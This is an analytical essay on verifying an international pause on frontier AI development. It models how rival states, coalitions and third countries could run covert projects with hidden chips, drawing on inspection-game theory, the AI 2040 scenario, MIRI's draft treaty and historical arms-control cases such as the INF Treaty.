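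Avenhaus and Kilgour likewise warn that fixing the division of effort in advance can waste much of it. An AI agreement that allocated inspectors by the number of declared data centers would repeat the IAEA's mistake, because a country with few data centers may be the closest to catching up. But a formula based on suspicion is hard to put in a treaty. Avenhaus and Canty note in *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) that the nuclear nonproliferation treaty originally stressed objectivity, and they look for a calculation that could justify treating states differently.

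Deterrence also becomes less dependable as the number of rivals grows, because it fails if even one government misjudges its chances. Suppose the inspectors' 37 percent chance of catching a cheat is enough to deter any government that weighs the payoffs correctly, but each of the five has a 5 percent chance of cheating anyway. The chance that at least one cheats without being caught is then about 15 percent. A leader that cannot survive a single successful cheat needs high detection rates even if nearly all of its rivals respond to incentives.

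### Imitation and shared suppliers

The joint risk formula assumes that the rivals decide independently. Kolokoltsov and Yang (2015), in *Inspection games in a mean field setting*, review models that make this assumption, including one in which adding or removing an inspected party leaves every other party's best strategy unchanged. In an earlier model they developed with a colleague, inspected parties meet at random and may copy whoever did better in the previous period. In their 2015 model, each party responds to the overall level of cheating.

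Links between rivals can make it less likely that anyone cheats successfully but more likely that several do. In the earlier example, each of five rivals had a 20 percent chance of cheating, and inspectors had a 90 percent chance of catching each cheat. If either all five cheat or none does, and inspectors still catch each one independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 8.2 percent, compared with 9.6 percent for unrelated rivals. The chance that two or more succeed rises from 0.4 percent to 1.6 percent.

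The number of rivals that cheat matters more if the leader fears an accident or a dangerous weapon than if it fears losing its position. Each additional covert program could cause an accident or produce a weapon, but five rivals that cheat successfully threaten the leader's position little more than the closest rival would alone.

Imitation does more damage if it makes rivals more willing to cheat. If one state learned that another had cheated without punishment, and the chance of cheating rose from 20 to 50 percent for all five states, the joint risk would rise from 9.6 to 23 percent. Competition may have a similar effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models competing companies that each bear only part of the danger their own speed creates. In this model, adding companies makes each one race harder, provided that the total danger at a given level of effort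 stays the same. The model covers open races between companies, so it is only indirect evidence about secret projects run by states.

If five states bought chips from the same smuggler, or hid their power use with the same trick, they might all escape detection. But inspectors who found the smuggler's customer list could expose all five at once. The leader therefore gains from treating any discovery as a lead on other states, and it should be wary of relying on one inspection method everywhere.

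### Which rivals count

The same inspectors are more likely to catch some rivals in time than others, because the time available depends on each rival's margin. The table adds rival C, a state 24 months behind. The other inputs are the same as for A earlier, with discovery equally likely in every month and taking 8 months on average.

| | Rival B | Rival A | Rival C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag behind the leader | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
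| Margin | 3 months | 9 months | 21 months |
| Limit on detection and response | 6 months | 18 months | 42 months |
| Time left for detection | 2 months | 14 months | 38 months |
| Chance of detection in time | 22% | 83% | 99% |
| Risk of successful cheating if *q* is 20% | 15.6% | 3.5% | 0.2% |

B adds nearly as much risk as five rivals like A or a hundred like C. If the agreement lasts only 24 months, C adds no risk, because even a project that started on the first day would gain only 12 months, and the leader's margin is 21 months.

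Deterrence widens the difference. A and C both face a chance of being stopped in time that is far above the 32 percent needed to deter a rival under Gan's payoffs. B's chance is only 22 percent, so it has a reason to cheat, and its *q* could be much higher than 20 percent. The leader could deter B by cutting the average detection delay from 8 months to about 5, or by cutting the response time from 4 months to just under 3. Cutting one month from the response helps as much as cutting almost three from detection, because the response takes up most of B's 6-month limit. The leader should therefore first count the rivals that can use up their margin before inspectors are likely to stop them, and give those rivals most of its attention.

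A distant rival may become a threat. In Gan's model, diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining capability gap every month, so a follower gains fastest when it is furthest behind. If the same rate held for C, which Gan does not test, diffusion alone would halve its capability gap in six and a half months. C would still need its own research to close the last part of the gap, but 0.5 would underestimate its closing speed over the first part.

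Cheaper AI development would also bring in new rivals. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that as dangerous capabilities require less compute, more actors can break an agreement and their sites become harder to find. They judge that inspectors could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100 equivalents if nobody tried to hide them, though this figure rests on a single analysis of satellite images. Smaller sites are much harder to detect, and even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents might escape detection if deliberately hidden. If the number of capable rivals doubled from five to ten while detection fell from 90 to 70 percent, the joint risk would rise from 9.6 to 46 percent.

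A leader that fears catastrophe more than losing its position has to rank its rivals differently. In the earlier example, the dangerous level of capability was 5 months of progress above A's, or 7 months below the leader's. B is already past that level, so catching it sooner would not keep it below. A could reach that level after 10 months of cheating. This leaves inspectors 6 months to find the project instead of 14, and the risk from A rises from 3.5 to 9.4 percent. C would need 34 months, and the risk from C stays around half a percent.

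## Trailing states that pool their secret work

Now suppose rival A brings several other states, all further behind than itself, into a covert project. The leader is still 12 months ahead of the group's most advanced member, so its margin is still 9 months. But the partners raise A's closing speed from 0.5 to 0.9. If detection still takes 8 months and the response 4, cheating shortens the lead by 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 months. This is more than the leader's margin, so it can no longer accept an agreement that was safe against A alone.

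Adding rival B to the group would do more damage. B is only 6 months behind, and it could give its partners its models and methods on the first day. The leader's margin against the whole group would then be 3 months, the same as its margin against B.

### Where the extra speed comes from

States that pool their secret work can combine their chips and money. If three states have each hidden the same number of chips, pooling gives them three times as many as each had alone. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so tripling the chips makes research about 1.73 times as fast. The gain is larger if a project needs a minimum number of chips, because three states that each have a third of that number can run the project only together.

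Partners can copy methods and trained models with almost no effort. When one of them finds a better way to train a model, the others can use it immediately without repeating the experiments that failed. But if three teams would all have made the same discovery, sharing it saves work without adding anything new.

Working together also has drawbacks. Partners can spread a training run over data centers in several countries, but distant machines exchange results more slowly than machines in one building. The governments have to agree on who pays, who works where and who controls the finished model. Each may also hold back its best methods in case the partnership ends. Even a close ally did this in early 1943, when the United States cut Britain off from most of its atomic bomb research. The two restored full cooperation only with an agreement that August.

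A rough formula combines these effects:

*c*′ = *c* × *m* × √(*k* × (1 − *w*)).

Here *c*′ is the group's closing speed, *k* is the ratio of its hidden chips to A's, *w* is the share of that compute lost to working together, and *m* is the gain from shared methods. If the group has three times A's hidden chips, loses 20 percent of that compute and gains 16 percent from shared methods, its closing speed is 0.5 × 1.16 × √2.4, or about 0.9.

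Partners help a rival most when it has to rely on its own research. The formula assumes that all of A's progress comes from its own research, but in Gan's scenario, 81 percent of early progress comes from diffusion, which would reach A with or without partners. If pooling sped up only the other 19 percent, A's closing speed would rise to just 0.58 and the loss from cheating to 6.9 months.

### Safe limits that add up to an unsafe total

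Inspectors can't find every chip, so in practice each state can hide a few under an agreement. With 12 months for detection and response, the leader can tolerate a closing speed of up to 0.75. By the square root rule, a single state would need 2.25 times as many hidden chips as A to reach that speed. Inspectors who kept every state below that number would protect the leader as long as the states worked alone.

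Three states that each hid as many chips as A would all be well below the limit. Together they would reach a closing speed of 0.87, and the leader would lose 10.4 months, even if they shared no methods. Protecting the leader against three equal partners would require limiting each to three-quarters of what A hides now. With five partners, the limit for each would be less than half of what A hides.

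Inspectors who reported on one country at a time could miss this, because each report would be reassuring and correct. A worldwide count of chips, like the one Koopmanschap and Barten describe, suits the problem better because it shows the total number missing, which is what matters if the owners of the missing chips may combine them.

### Whether a wider secret leaks sooner

A project that spans several countries involves more officials, engineers and buildings, any of which could expose it. If detection takes 5 months instead of 8, the leader loses 0.9 × (5 + 4) = 8.1 months to the pooled project, which is tolerable again but still more than the 6 months lost to A alone. The partners would gain nothing by pooling only if detection took less than about 2.7 months.

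The more the partners leak, the sooner the secret work is discovered. If discovery is equally likely in every month, an average of 8 months to discovery for A alone means a monthly chance of about one in eight, and an average of 5 months means one in five. To cut the average from 8 months to 5, the partners together must leak about 60 percent as readily as A does. The table assumes that every partner has as many hidden chips as A, and leaves out shared methods and losses.

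| Equal partners, including A | Closing speed | Cost if detection stays at 8 months | Cost if every partner leaks as readily as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 8.5 months | 5.7 months |
| 3 | 0.87 | 10.4 months | 5.8 months |
| 4 | 1.00 | 12.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 6 | 1.22 | 14.7 months | 6.5 months |

Three partners are enough to break the agreement if they keep secrets perfectly, but if each leaks as readily as A, six do hardly more harm than A alone. The actual harm is probably between these two cases, since a state that contributes only money or chips could limit the secret to a few officials.

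The atomic bomb project of the Second World War shows that bringing in a partner can add leaks without exposing the work to every rival. Two of the physicists who gave the project's secrets to the Soviet Union, Klaus Fuchs and Alan Nunn May, came from the British side, though Americans such as Theodore Hall also spied. But Germany, the enemy the project was racing, never learned how far the work had advanced. A leader therefore cannot count on a leak from trailing states' joint work reaching its own intelligence service.

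The leader may also respond more slowly even though it detects the cheating faster, because it has to confront several governments at once. If detection takes 5 months, the response can take at most 5. If the response took 6, the leader would lose 9.9 months and the agreement would fail again.

The 5-month figure is also only an average. The leader has to discover the pooled project within 6 months to protect its reserve, and there is a 30 percent chance that it won't, compared with 17 percent for A alone. If the group is as likely to cheat as A was, at 20 percent, the risk of successful cheating is about 6 percent. The risk would be about 4 percent if A and two distant states like C each considered cheating separately. Partners that are harmless alone can therefore make the leader less safe, even if their involvement means the project is discovered three months sooner.

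### The covert project in *AI 2040*

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Thomas Larsen and five co-authors published in July 2026, contains the most detailed public model of a covert AI project. It recommends a course of action called Plan A and works out what might follow. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They make all AI research public and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040.

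Under the agreement, the two countries jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones to data centers that both can audit. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, partly through the manufacturers' customer records. If China hid the other 1.5 percent, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

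The scenario has about 200 million H100 equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the missing 1.5 percent would be 3 million. The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world total without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That is 200,000 to 2.8 million, with a median of 1.5 million. In the branch where China cheats, its project has about 500,000, or 0.25 percent. The 98.5 percent figure therefore allows for a project slightly larger than the top of the estimated range and six times as large as the one in the story. By the square root rule, it would do research about 2.4 times as fast as the project in the story.

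A member of the scenario's team, commenting on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), said that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading labs had before the deal. The commenter gave such a project about a 10 percent chance of building AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040 without being caught. The commenter also saw about a 50 percent chance that the deal would collapse or badly weaken by 2040, so the team worries more about that than about a secret project.

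Plan A is designed to keep covert projects slow. It lets legal AI improve mainly through more chips and holds back progress in algorithms, because a covert project can copy a published algorithm but not a chip. Joint control of chip production would also make it hard to replace hidden chips as they wear out. In Gan's model, by contrast, a follower's compute keeps growing during a pause.

The team's members disagreed about covert projects while writing and remain very uncertain. They are confident that a project would be discovered by 2040, largely because they expect better tools by then, such as reliable lie detectors. Without those tools, they still think discovery is very likely but are less sure. They also find covert projects much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has begun to greatly speed up AI research. That concern was more pressing by December 2026 than it had been in July.

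Recent chip smuggling suggests that a hidden stock of this size is plausible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents to China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, which is more than the covert project in the story has and about a third of China's total compute. Those controls were much weaker than Plan A's inspections would be, and the smuggled chips did not all go to one project. But the smuggling shows that one country could build up a stock this large without the leader knowing where it was, or even its size to within a factor of five.

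Critics are more worried about algorithms. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one commenter argued that researchers will probably discover a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which a limit on large data centers would not stop. Another replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute. The team member who commented on Mowshowitz's post was similarly doubtful about designs modeled on the brain, because people have tried them for a long time without success and Plan A gives them no obvious new advantage. That record is a reasonable guide to the chance of such a discovery in any one year, but a weaker guide to the chance over an 11-year agreement during which AI systems as able as top experts are at work.

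If a partnership did find such a method, the number of chips it had hidden would hardly matter. More partners would mean more teams looking for the method, and only one would have to succeed.

Publishing all research also helps anyone who cheats. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, quotes a passage in which researchers make public progress on models that learn while in use. The scenario itself calls this "a huge gift" to any covert projects that exist. But open research removes one reason to form a coalition, because when the best methods are already public, partners mainly gain each other's chips and secret discoveries.

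The commenter who feared efficient algorithms wanted to restrict publication instead and place Chinese and American researchers in each other's labs. Someone else objected that both governments would then know about any dangerous method, and each could run it in secret. Restricting publication would also give other states more to gain from pooling what they know.

### What several such projects would add up to

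Five projects like the one in *AI 2040* would together have 2.5 million H100 equivalents, or 1.25 percent of the world's total, which is within the range that the supplement gives for China alone. Pooling their chips would give them about a sixth of the compute that the leading labs had before the deal, compared with a thirtieth for one project alone. Their research would go about 2.2 times as fast.

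Five states probably could not each hide so much. Plan A hardly considers the possibility. Astral Codex Ten says other countries would join later, almost as observers, and calls this a "nice gesture" because none of them could do much with AI anyway. Rodriguez and Cox give the wider membership more weight. In their summary of a July 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, they write that the deal would eventually include every country with a major AI program or a part of the chip supply chain.

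*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a plan for a joint AI project of mid-sized "bridge powers", puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 percent and China's at 15, leaving about 10 percent for everyone else. If all of those other states joined China and hid the same proportion of their chips as it did, the hidden stock would grow by two-thirds and research would speed up by about 29 percent. A project that would have taken China ten years would take a little under eight.

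If rival A gained partners on the same scale, its closing speed would rise from 0.5 to about 0.65 and the leader's loss from cheating would rise to 7.7 months, which is within its margin. To reach 0.9, the partners would need more chips, a much better record of hiding them, or methods that A lacks. For now, whether China is hiding 200,000 or 2.8 million H100 equivalents should concern the leader more than who else might contribute. That would change if compute spread more evenly around the world.

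States could also leave an agreement together and openly, taking their licensed chips with them. Their total compute would then matter, not just the small part they had hidden. Mowshowitz reports that Tom Davidson, a critic of Plan A, calls the large stock of restricted chips "dry tinder" for this reason. Part of the scenario's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's data centers if the deal broke down.

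### An open project of mid-sized powers

Abecassis and colleagues want bridge powers to build advanced models together, openly and legally, to avoid depending on American or Chinese ones. Their plan is useful evidence about pooling because it describes what such states could contribute and what obstacles they would face.

The case for pooling chips is that developing a model costs the same however many countries use it. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost 6.6 billion dollars in 2028, up from half a billion in 2025, and that a leading cluster of chips will cost almost 21 billion. They warn that these projections are unreliable. The European Union has committed more than 20 billion euros to AI computing, about enough for one such cluster. Five planned "gigafactories" would have at least 100,000 AI chips each. Together they would have roughly as much hardware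 as the covert project in *AI 2040*, though at publicly known sites.

The plan is more optimistic about talent. By its count, 87 of the 100 most cited researchers in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That includes everyone who left such a country for an American lab. They might be persuaded to return, but the count doesn't show how many would.

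Some of the plan's details suggest how much pooling would lose. It proposes a few central facilities, fewer than the number of member states, because top researchers need to work in one place. Data centers in different countries could share some training work, and a French and British collaboration has shown that computing centers can contribute to the same training without sharing their data. But chips concentrated in one place would still have a small advantage. The greater danger is slow decisions. Abecassis and colleagues note that long searches for consensus have held back earlier multinational projects, and that organizational models such as CERN, the European physics laboratory, would need major changes to move fast enough. They also concede that the partners would still depend on American chips.

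A secret version of the project would lose much of the plan's appeal. Abecassis and colleagues hope to recruit with an inspiring mission, good salaries and a reputation for responsible work, but nobody can advertise a covert project. They think the partners can probably get enough chips to produce frontier models in the next few years, but would probably need to invest significantly more to keep up as the frontier moves. Because this estimate comes from supporters of the idea, a secret coalition of the same states would probably do worse, and a closing speed of 0.9 looks high for it.

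An open project could still make a later secret one easier, because its members would already have shared software, joint teams and a way to divide costs. These are the things a new coalition would find hardest to set up unnoticed. A leader could reasonably ask to inspect a joint project as a whole instead of leaving each member's share to that member's own inspectors.

### Counting allies in earlier arms races

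Britain faced the same question about warships. The Naval Defence Act of 1889 adopted what became known as the two-power standard, which held that the Royal Navy should be at least as strong as the next two largest navies combined. Those belonged to France and Russia, which did not become allies until the early 1890s. Britain planned for a coalition this early because the ships needed to face one would take years to build.

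The Act paid for ten battleships. Over the following years France and Russia built about twelve between them, and in 1894 Britain began another large program. A leader that insists on outmatching a possible coalition gives the coalition's members a reason to build more and to work together. Britain eventually eased the pressure through diplomacy, settling its main disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. By then Germany and the United States were becoming the second and third largest naval powers, and few in London expected to fight the Americans. In 1912 Winston Churchill, who ran the Admiralty, announced a different standard, under which Britain would have 60 percent more of the largest modern battleships than Germany alone.

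Britain never tried to match every other navy at once. A leader in AI could likewise test an agreement against its main rival and that rival's most likely partner. In the running example, the leader passes this two-power test even if the partner never leaks, since it loses 8.5 months to two equal partners, but it fails a three-power test. The comparison makes the AI leader's position look easier than it is, because battleships took years to build in public view and Britain could count them.

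In the early 1980s the Soviet Union felt outnumbered. When talks with the United States on intermediate-range missiles opened in Geneva in November 1981, Soviet negotiators insisted on counting British and French missiles with the American ones. In December 1982 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov offered to keep only 162 intermediate-range missiles in Europe if the United States deployed none of its new ones there. That matched the British and French total of 64 missiles on British submarines, 80 on French submarines and 18 on land in France.

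Moscow argued that a British warhead would do as much damage as an American one. Washington answered that it did not command the British and French forces and could not negotiate for either country, and that a right to match all the other nuclear powers together would make the Soviet Union stronger than any one of them. Britain was more closely tied to the United States than France was. It had bought its missiles from the Americans and assigned its submarines to NATO except in a supreme national emergency, while France kept its forces outside NATO's military command.

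The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, as the new American missiles began to arrive in Europe. The two sides signed the INF Treaty in 1987 only after Moscow dropped its demand to count British and French missiles, which the treaty left out. Mikhail Gorbachev had several reasons for wanting an agreement, but the Soviet Union could make this concession because it kept thousands of long-range warheads, a large enough margin to leave its rival's allies out of the count.

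Either side could raise the same dispute over an AI agreement. Mowshowitz cites two critics of Plan A, Yishan and Prakash, who doubt that China would accept a deal that keeps it behind the United States. If Washington also demanded a lead large enough to cover China and all its possible partners, Beijing could reply, as Moscow did, that the United States has allies too.

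## Secret development in third countries

Most countries would be neither the leader nor its main rival, and many might never join an agreement between the two. Rival C, which is 24 months behind the leader, can represent these third countries. In the earlier comparison, C added almost nothing to the risk of successful cheating, and nothing if the agreement lasted only two years.

A third country, C, can still ruin an agreement that would be safe if the leader faced only A. C could catch up with the leader by itself or pass chips, models or methods to A. A might also come to fear C and then cheat or leave the agreement. The leader might have to respond to violations by A and C at the same time. The leader should worry most about C's effect on A, because C could help or frighten A long before it threatened the leader directly.

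### Catching up alone

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In the draft, MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, the next closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

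The estimate for China is consistent with the six- and seven-month lags that CAISI and Epoch measured, but catching up could take longer, as it does in Gan's scenario.

The estimate for everyone else is less well supported. MIRI cites Artificial Analysis, a website that ranks AI models, but does not explain how it derived an estimate of a couple of years from the rankings. Newer comparisons help little because they leave out almost every third country.

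Chip counts can be used for a rough check. Suppose C had all the compute that Abecassis and colleagues place outside the United States and China, about 10 percent of the world's total, compared with America's 75 percent. By the square root rule, C's own research would go about 37 percent as fast as American research did before the halt, and C would need 57 months to use up the leader's 21-month margin. A single country would have fewer chips and need longer. But C could learn a great deal from work the leader had already published, so it might need only a couple of years.

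C's research could also speed up if experts moved there. MIRI guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at about a third of their present rate. An agreement that shut down their projects in the United States and China would leave some of them looking for new employers. They would still need chips for their experiments, and C would have few.

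If C has not joined the agreement, it can do all this openly without breaking any promise. A leader that wants to pause for a year or two can probably accept that. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, and a halt that long would have to include every country able to obtain chips.

### What C could pass to A

Suppose C gives A a model or a method that saves A 4 months of work. A's lag falls from 12 months to 8, and the leader's margin falls from 9 months to 5. A's covert project still gains 6 months before the leader's response takes effect, so the leader ends up 2 months ahead, less than its reserve. The agreement has failed even though A's project ran no faster and the inspectors worked as well as before.

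If a transfer is worth *X* months, the one-rival rule becomes

*X* + *c* × (*D* + *R*) ≤ *L* − *S*.

In the running example, the leader can tolerate a transfer worth up to 3 months of progress. The timing of the transfer doesn't matter, as long as it comes before the response takes effect. Chips help A more gradually, by raising its closing speed. The agreement would not fail until A had 1.25 times as many chips from abroad as it has hidden at home.

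C could help a country 12 months ahead of it, because C can pass on anything it has access to, whoever made it. A country with weak models of its own may host data centers with American chips, and some of those data centers may hold copies of American models. If a thief in C took the leader's best model and gave it to A, the transfer would be worth up to 12 months, and C's government might not know about it. C's researchers could also find a useful method that stronger labs had missed.

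The leader might not learn of the transfer until much later. Until then, it would still believe it was 12 months ahead and had 9 months to spare.

A could also send forbidden work to C. In a post on countries outside the agreement, MIRI warns that members might secretly move research to unmonitored places. Germany did something similar after the First World War, when the Treaty of Versailles banned it from having an air force and Allied inspectors worked in the country until 1927. From 1925 to 1933, the German army trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, which had not signed the treaty and where the inspectors had no right to go. The school gave the later Luftwaffe some of its first trained officers.

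### Leaks that have already happened

An agreement would have to deal with the ways chips, models and methods already reach China. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies it accuses.

American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to Anthropic. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s cost about $500,000. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 80,000 H100s, about an eighth of Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. Smugglers have often used buyers in Southeast Asia.

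Chinese companies can also use chips located abroad. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centers, on chips that American companies may not sell to China. This is legal because the American rules cover chip sales but not remote access. Inspectors who counted chips only in China would miss these. If the host countries joined an agreement, they would have to declare the data centers and let inspectors check what the chips were being used for. If they stayed out, A could train a forbidden model there without hiding any chips at home.

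Rivals can copy a model through its answers. Anthropic alleges that Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts, collect the outputs of American models on a large scale and train their own models on those outputs. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. Blocking customers in China is not enough to stop it, because accounts can be opened from anywhere. Copying would matter less during a halt, but a leader that reserved its best model for trusted partners abroad would have to worry about each partner's security as well as its own.

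Nobody has measured how many months these leaks take off the lead. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which depends on closing the leaks. If the lead is about six months now, closing them would add at least six months. This overestimates their effect to the extent that the lead would grow anyway as the United States pulled further ahead in chips. Even so, a transfer that shortens the lead by 4 months seems plausible.

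### When the main rival fears the third country

Suppose the leader and A have halted, and C has not joined the halt. A is 12 months ahead of C and, like the leader, wants to keep a 3-month reserve. The table shows how long each could let C develop AI freely before using up its own margin.

| C's pace compared with the frontier's normal pace | A's margin lasts | The leader's margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
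| 1.0 | 9 months | 21 months |
| 0.5 | 18 months | 42 months |
| 0.37 | 24 months | 57 months |

A's margin runs out in less than half the time, so a leader that looks only at its own margin will underestimate the urgency. A might start a covert project just to stay ahead of C, but the project would still shorten the leader's lead. A might also leave the agreement openly. According to MIRI, if one state races to build superintelligence and the others are not sure they can stop it, they may abandon the agreement and join in.

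The INF Treaty shows how countries outside an agreement can put pressure on it. The treaty bound the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, but left everyone else free to build intermediate-range missiles. In February 2007 Vladimir Putin complained that North Korea, South Korea, India, Iran, Pakistan and Israel all had them. That October, the two governments jointly invited other countries to give up these missiles too, but the effort failed.

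Russia then cheated with the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the State Department found Russia in violation in every annual report from 2014 to 2018. The Carnegie Endowment says Russia tried to disguise the missile by testing it from a fixed launcher at ranges beyond 500 kilometers, which the treaty allowed, and then from a mobile launcher at shorter ranges. The United States worked out that both sets of tests involved the same missile.

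In February 2019 the Trump administration suspended its obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and gave six months' notice that it would withdraw. The White House (2019) blamed Russia, which it said had refused to comply after nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings. It added that China and Iran, which had never joined the treaty, each had more than 1,000 missiles in the range it covered. Trump said that the United States could not be the only country bound by the treaty, and PBS reported that American officials feared China was gaining a significant advantage in Asia. But ABC News (2019) quoted a senior official who denied that any country except Russia had influenced the decision.

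That denial is hard to accept in full. The United States had stayed in the treaty for years while China built up its missiles, and for about five years after first accusing Russia of cheating. In December 2017 the administration was still planning to bring Russia back into compliance, so the withdrawal surprised many observers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*. The day after the treaty ended in August 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he wanted to place new missiles in Asia soon.

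Russia's cheating was probably a larger cause of the withdrawal than China's missiles. Without the cheating, Washington would have had a much weaker case to put to its NATO allies, who supported the withdrawal. China's missiles made leaving the treaty more attractive, and the administration's general distrust of arms control treaties also mattered. It is hard to say whether the treaty would have survived without those missiles, but Washington would have had more reason to keep pressing Moscow.

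A leader in AI could react the same way, tolerating less cheating by A as C grew stronger. If the leader raised its reserve from 3 months to 7, it would have to reject the agreement even if C had never given A anything.

### Two violations at once

Suppose the leader discovers covert projects in A and C in the same month but can deal with only one at a time. If it spends 4 months on C first, A's project runs for 16 months instead of 12 and gains 8 months. The 9-month margin still covers that gain, but it would not if C had also given A help worth more than a month.

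The leader could avoid the delay by restarting its own development, which would respond to every rival at once. But if only C has cheated, a restart breaks the leader's promise to A, and A will probably restart too. Sanctions, sabotage or threats of force can target C alone, but they take up the time of officials, intelligence agencies and allies that the leader may need elsewhere. A and C could exploit this limit by starting their projects at the same time. They would not have to share technology, so they would leave little evidence of cooperation.

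The United States faced a similar problem in the winter of 2002 to 2003. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in December and announced in January that it was leaving the nuclear nonproliferation treaty. The United States was then preparing to invade Iraq, which it accused of hiding banned weapons. It invaded in March and found no active weapons programs. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. The United States had committed its army to Iraq, which turned out to be the lesser threat. It might have failed to stop North Korea in any case, since North Korea could have responded to an attack by shelling Seoul.

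### Rules for states outside the agreement

MIRI's draft agreement is meant to stop third countries from becoming competitors or suppliers. Members could not normally sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a state outside the agreement. Even between members, a sale of chipmaking machines would need approval from both the United States and China. Members and their citizens could not fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere. MIRI wrote this rule with a case in mind where a company in one country evades the ban by hiring someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

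A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and let inspectors remove or disable its large chip clusters. If credible evidence showed that any state, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage the project or, as a last resort, destroy its hardware. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

These rules do less to help the leader find secret work in C. The draft encourages members to look for dangerous projects in outside countries but does not require it. Inspectors would have no right to enter those countries. They could demand entry to a suspicious site in a member state, but only if both the United States and China agreed, so A could block an inspection of a friendly country. MIRI also expects monitoring to be most expensive at the start, when few members share the cost and there are many outsiders to watch.

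Punishment may not work either. MIRI presents North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat countries that seek dangerous technology, but acknowledges in its draft that North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Force might succeed where sanctions failed, but only if A did not intervene. If A regarded C as an ally, the leader would have to weigh the danger from C's data centers against the danger of a war with A.

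### Dependence on American and Chinese chips

MIRI thinks most of the problems that third countries pose would disappear if they could not get chips. The suppliers are the same few companies that inspectors would watch under any agreement. The draft suggests that Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the processors, could accept inspections without becoming a formal party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. A country outside the agreement could keep the chips it had, but they would wear out and become obsolete. It could rent chips in member states only under supervision.

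C could make little progress with a small hidden stock of chips. The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100 equivalents without monitoring. MIRI calculates that a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the draft's limit on training, which is lower than the computation used for DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model. But larger stocks could also escape monitoring. MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100 equivalents would remain unmonitored worldwide, and some of them could end up in C.

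Better algorithms would make these chips more useful. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and about 40 in five. The draft would ban the research behind this trend, but a country outside the agreement could continue it. MIRI thinks a country with little compute would need many years to cancel out the members' advantage. That is plausible if C works alone, but less so if it could hire many of the best researchers.

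The two powers may also supply the chips themselves. Anthropic wants the United States to sell more AI hardware and models abroad. In the less favorable of its two scenarios for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba have built data centers across poorer countries using older Chinese chips. An agreement reached after such a boom would have to cover far more sites in third countries than one reached now.

If both the leader and A refuse to supply C, C stays far behind and has few chips to share. If A is willing to cheat, it can send its own chips to C and run the project there. The leader can therefore largely ignore C as a competitor while C depends on American or Chinese chips, but it still has to watch for chips, models and researchers moving between C and A.

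### Sharing benefits so that laggards stay out

The leader could also try to make C less interested in competing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race between two states, one of them ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research. Research may produce a useful discovery, and any discovery may be a breakthrough that wins the race. Research may also cause an accident that harms both states.

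The leader and the laggard can make a deal in which the laggard stops its research. Every time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard something older, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, they go back to the outcome they would have had without the deal, which is often a race. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and both face fewer accidents.

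Whether the deal holds can depend on how far the laggard is behind the leader. In one worked example, it holds only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing because it has little to fear. However, if the everyday benefits of AI are small enough, a distant laggard will stay out of the race even without a deal.

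Sharing technology with a laggard can keep it from racing when paying it might not. If the leader paid the laggard to do nothing, the gap would grow until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader would then stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the money and race at once. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race if the leader breaks the agreement.

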